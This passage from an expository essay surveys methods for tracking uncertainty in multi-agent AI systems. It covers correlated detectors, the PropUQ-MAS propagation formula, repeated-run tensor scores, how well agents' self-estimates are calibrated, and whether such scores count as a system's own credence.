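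probability of both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

A correlation of 0.33 would bring *h* to the controller's threshold. Some positive correlation is likely, since scars tend to cause shadows, but neither detector can report it because each has access to only one of the two facts.

They use the same formula to show that a chain of well-calibrated steps may not be well calibrated as a whole. Suppose the success of two steps depends on the same coin flip. If both succeed on heads, each step succeeds half the time, and so does the chain. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, each still succeeds half the time, but the chain never does. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives 0.25 in both cases.

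Xia and colleagues define propagation as an uncertainty signal crossing a boundary where its scope, form, user or role in decisions changes. Their taxonomy distinguishes propagation within one request to a model, between components of the system, and from the system to people and organisations. For every signal, they record what it is about, whose uncertainty it expresses, what it is used for and where it becomes available.

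In Xia and colleagues' office assistant, for example, a signal that starts as the model's doubt about a draft can reach a member of staff as a warning that the information needed for the decision is missing. They add that once a signal is lost between two components, no later audit can restore it. The controller that records *s* without its 0.85 loses a signal in this way.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, offer a formula for passing uncertainty through a group of agents. They draw the group's messages as a graph, with an arrow from each output to every later output that uses it. Each output *v* has a local uncertainty *u*, the probability that the agent makes a mistake of its own. For each earlier output *p* that it uses, a number α expresses how far the agent accepts it. The probability *r* that an output is wrong is then

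*r*ᵥ = 1 − (1 − *u*ᵥ) × the product of (1 − α*r*ₚ) over all the earlier outputs *p* that *v* uses.

In one of the paper's examples, four painters each work three eighths of every day for three weeks, and the agents must work out how many hours each painter worked. The right answer is 189. Two agents wrongly divide this by four and get 47.25, with uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.30. A third agent answers 189, with an uncertainty of 0.05. A fourth agent, which summarises the others' work, reports accepting the wrong answers to degree 0.9 and the right one to degree 0.3. It answers 47.25 with a local uncertainty of only 0.10. The formula gives an uncertainty of 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 ≈ 0.469, which is a much better warning that the answer may be wrong.

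The formula assumes that errors from different sources are independent and that a single accepted error makes the result wrong. This suits *h*, which requires both *s* and *r*, but not an ensemble. If the controller fully accepted both image models' reports of a shadow and made no mistakes of its own, the formula would give an error probability of 1 − 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.49, or a confidence of only 0.51. Every additional model that agreed would lower this confidence, whereas agreement between independent sources should raise it.

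Liu and colleagues tested the method on mathematical, medical and programming questions, using groups of agents, usually four, arranged in a chain, in a hierarchy or without a leader. The agents ran on small open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They compared the method with the last agent's stated confidence and with the probability that agent assigned to its own text. One measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 for guessing).

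For final answers, the formula raised AUROC by a median of 7.32% relative to the baselines. It raised a second measure by 41.36%. This measure is higher when rejecting the most uncertain answers first removes wrong answers early. For answers from agents in the middle of the process, the average gains were 6.10% and 47.58%. The percentages on the second measure are large partly because the baselines were close to zero. AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.791 in one of the best cases, a chain of agents answering medical questions, but it fell in a few cases.

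The agents report their own acceptance scores, so the scores' accuracy matters. When an earlier answer was wrong, agents that reported the lowest range of acceptance scores repeated the error 5% of the time, and those that reported the highest range repeated it 97% of the time. However, setting every α to 1 made the results only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the improvement came from including the earlier agents' uncertainty at all.

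In *Every Response Counts*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty by comparing repeated runs of the whole system, rather than following it from message to message. They run the system ten times on the same task, turn every step of every agent into a vector, and arrange the vectors in an array by run, agent and step. They then use tensor decomposition to approximate the array by combining a few patterns. If the runs are much alike, a few patterns reproduce them well. The uncertainty score is the sum of the errors from approximations with different numbers of patterns.

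The tests compared this score with three kinds of baseline: how far the answers from different runs agreed, the model's own estimate that its answer was true, and a method that weights the uncertainty of individual steps. They used three multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o and two smaller open models, and another language model judged the answers. The new score had the highest AUROC in every comparison on mathematics, multi-step questions and general knowledge, but its values were only between about 0.55 and 0.75. In the most favourable case it reached 0.735, against 0.562 for the best baseline. The new score also needs ten runs for every question.

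In the medical system, repeated runs cannot reveal uncertainty that the controller always discards. If the image model outputs 0.85 every time and the controller records *s* every time, the ten runs will agree just as well as they would if the output were 0.99. The score measures whether the system behaves consistently, so it also cannot detect a mistake that the system makes every time.

### Predicting errors and being uncertain

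All of these experiments test whether a score predicts errors. It is a separate question whether the system itself is uncertain, and the experiments by Lin and colleagues show how far the two can come apart. They asked agents at every step to estimate the probability that they would succeed in the end. The baseline estimated this probability from the step number alone, using the success rates of other runs. In one task, an agent searched for facts to answer a question in at most six steps. In the other, an agent had up to 50 steps to complete a chore in a simulated household. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual rate of success:

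| Model and task | AUROC, agent's estimate | AUROC, step number | Calibration error, agent's estimate | Calibration error, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

On the household tasks, the step number was a much better predictor than the estimates, because agents that were going to fail usually continued until they ran out of steps. Llama's estimates did worse than guessing. On the questions, the differences were too uncertain to favour either predictor. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered more of the same questions correctly but had a higher calibration error, 0.248. However, its estimates ranked its successes and failures better than the step number did.

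The averages don't show how the error changes during a run. On the household tasks, Qwen's estimates were about 12 percentage points too low during the first ten steps and 42 points too high during the last ten. The steps in these runs were also not independent. Multiplying the success rates of Qwen's first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of getting through them without a mistake, but the actual figure was 62%.

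The step number predicts failure, but an agent is not in doubt merely because it has reached step 45. The number counts as the agent's uncertainty only if it makes the agent hesitate, ask for help or change its plan. Llama's estimates were poor, but they could still express its uncertainty if they had such effects. The experiment measured only how well the estimates predicted success.

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a related change in engineering. Traditional methods attach an uncertainty score to a finished answer, while newer ones use the score as the system works, for example to decide whether to call a search tool or reason for longer. One method in the survey used such a score to cut computation by more than half while improving accuracy. On the functional account, a score that controls the system's next step can be the system's own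 uncertainty, whereas a score attached afterwards belongs to whoever evaluates the system.

The score of Chen and colleagues can measure variation that only an outside observer sees or variation that the system itself uses. If an engineer runs the medical system ten times and compares the results, she measures variation that no single run contains. But if the controller starts the ten runs itself and requests a follow-up whenever they diverge, the variation affects what the larger system does. The same distinction applies to the 0.469 in the example of the painters, which existed only in the monitor while the summarising agent went ahead with an uncertainty of 0.10.

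The requirements for a score also depend on its use. Zhang and colleagues report that well-calibrated confidence is often poor at separating right from wrong lines of reasoning about a single question, which a system must do to choose between them. Lin and colleagues adjusted Llama's estimates to match its actual rates of success, which reduced the calibration error to below 0.001, but the adjusted estimates were nearly constant and separated successes from failures no better than chance (AUROC 0.498). A high risk of failure also does not always call for intervention, since an agent can close a file it opened by mistake but cannot take back an email it sent to the wrong person.

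The same distinction applies to the two image models. If the controller uses linear pooling, it doesn't record *s* because the pooled probability is only 0.725, so 0.725 is the system's credence on the functional account. An engineer may find from the training records that the models' errors are independent and that 0.895 would have matched the results better. That would be a good reason to change the pooling rule, but it would be wrong to report that the system was already 89.5% confident.
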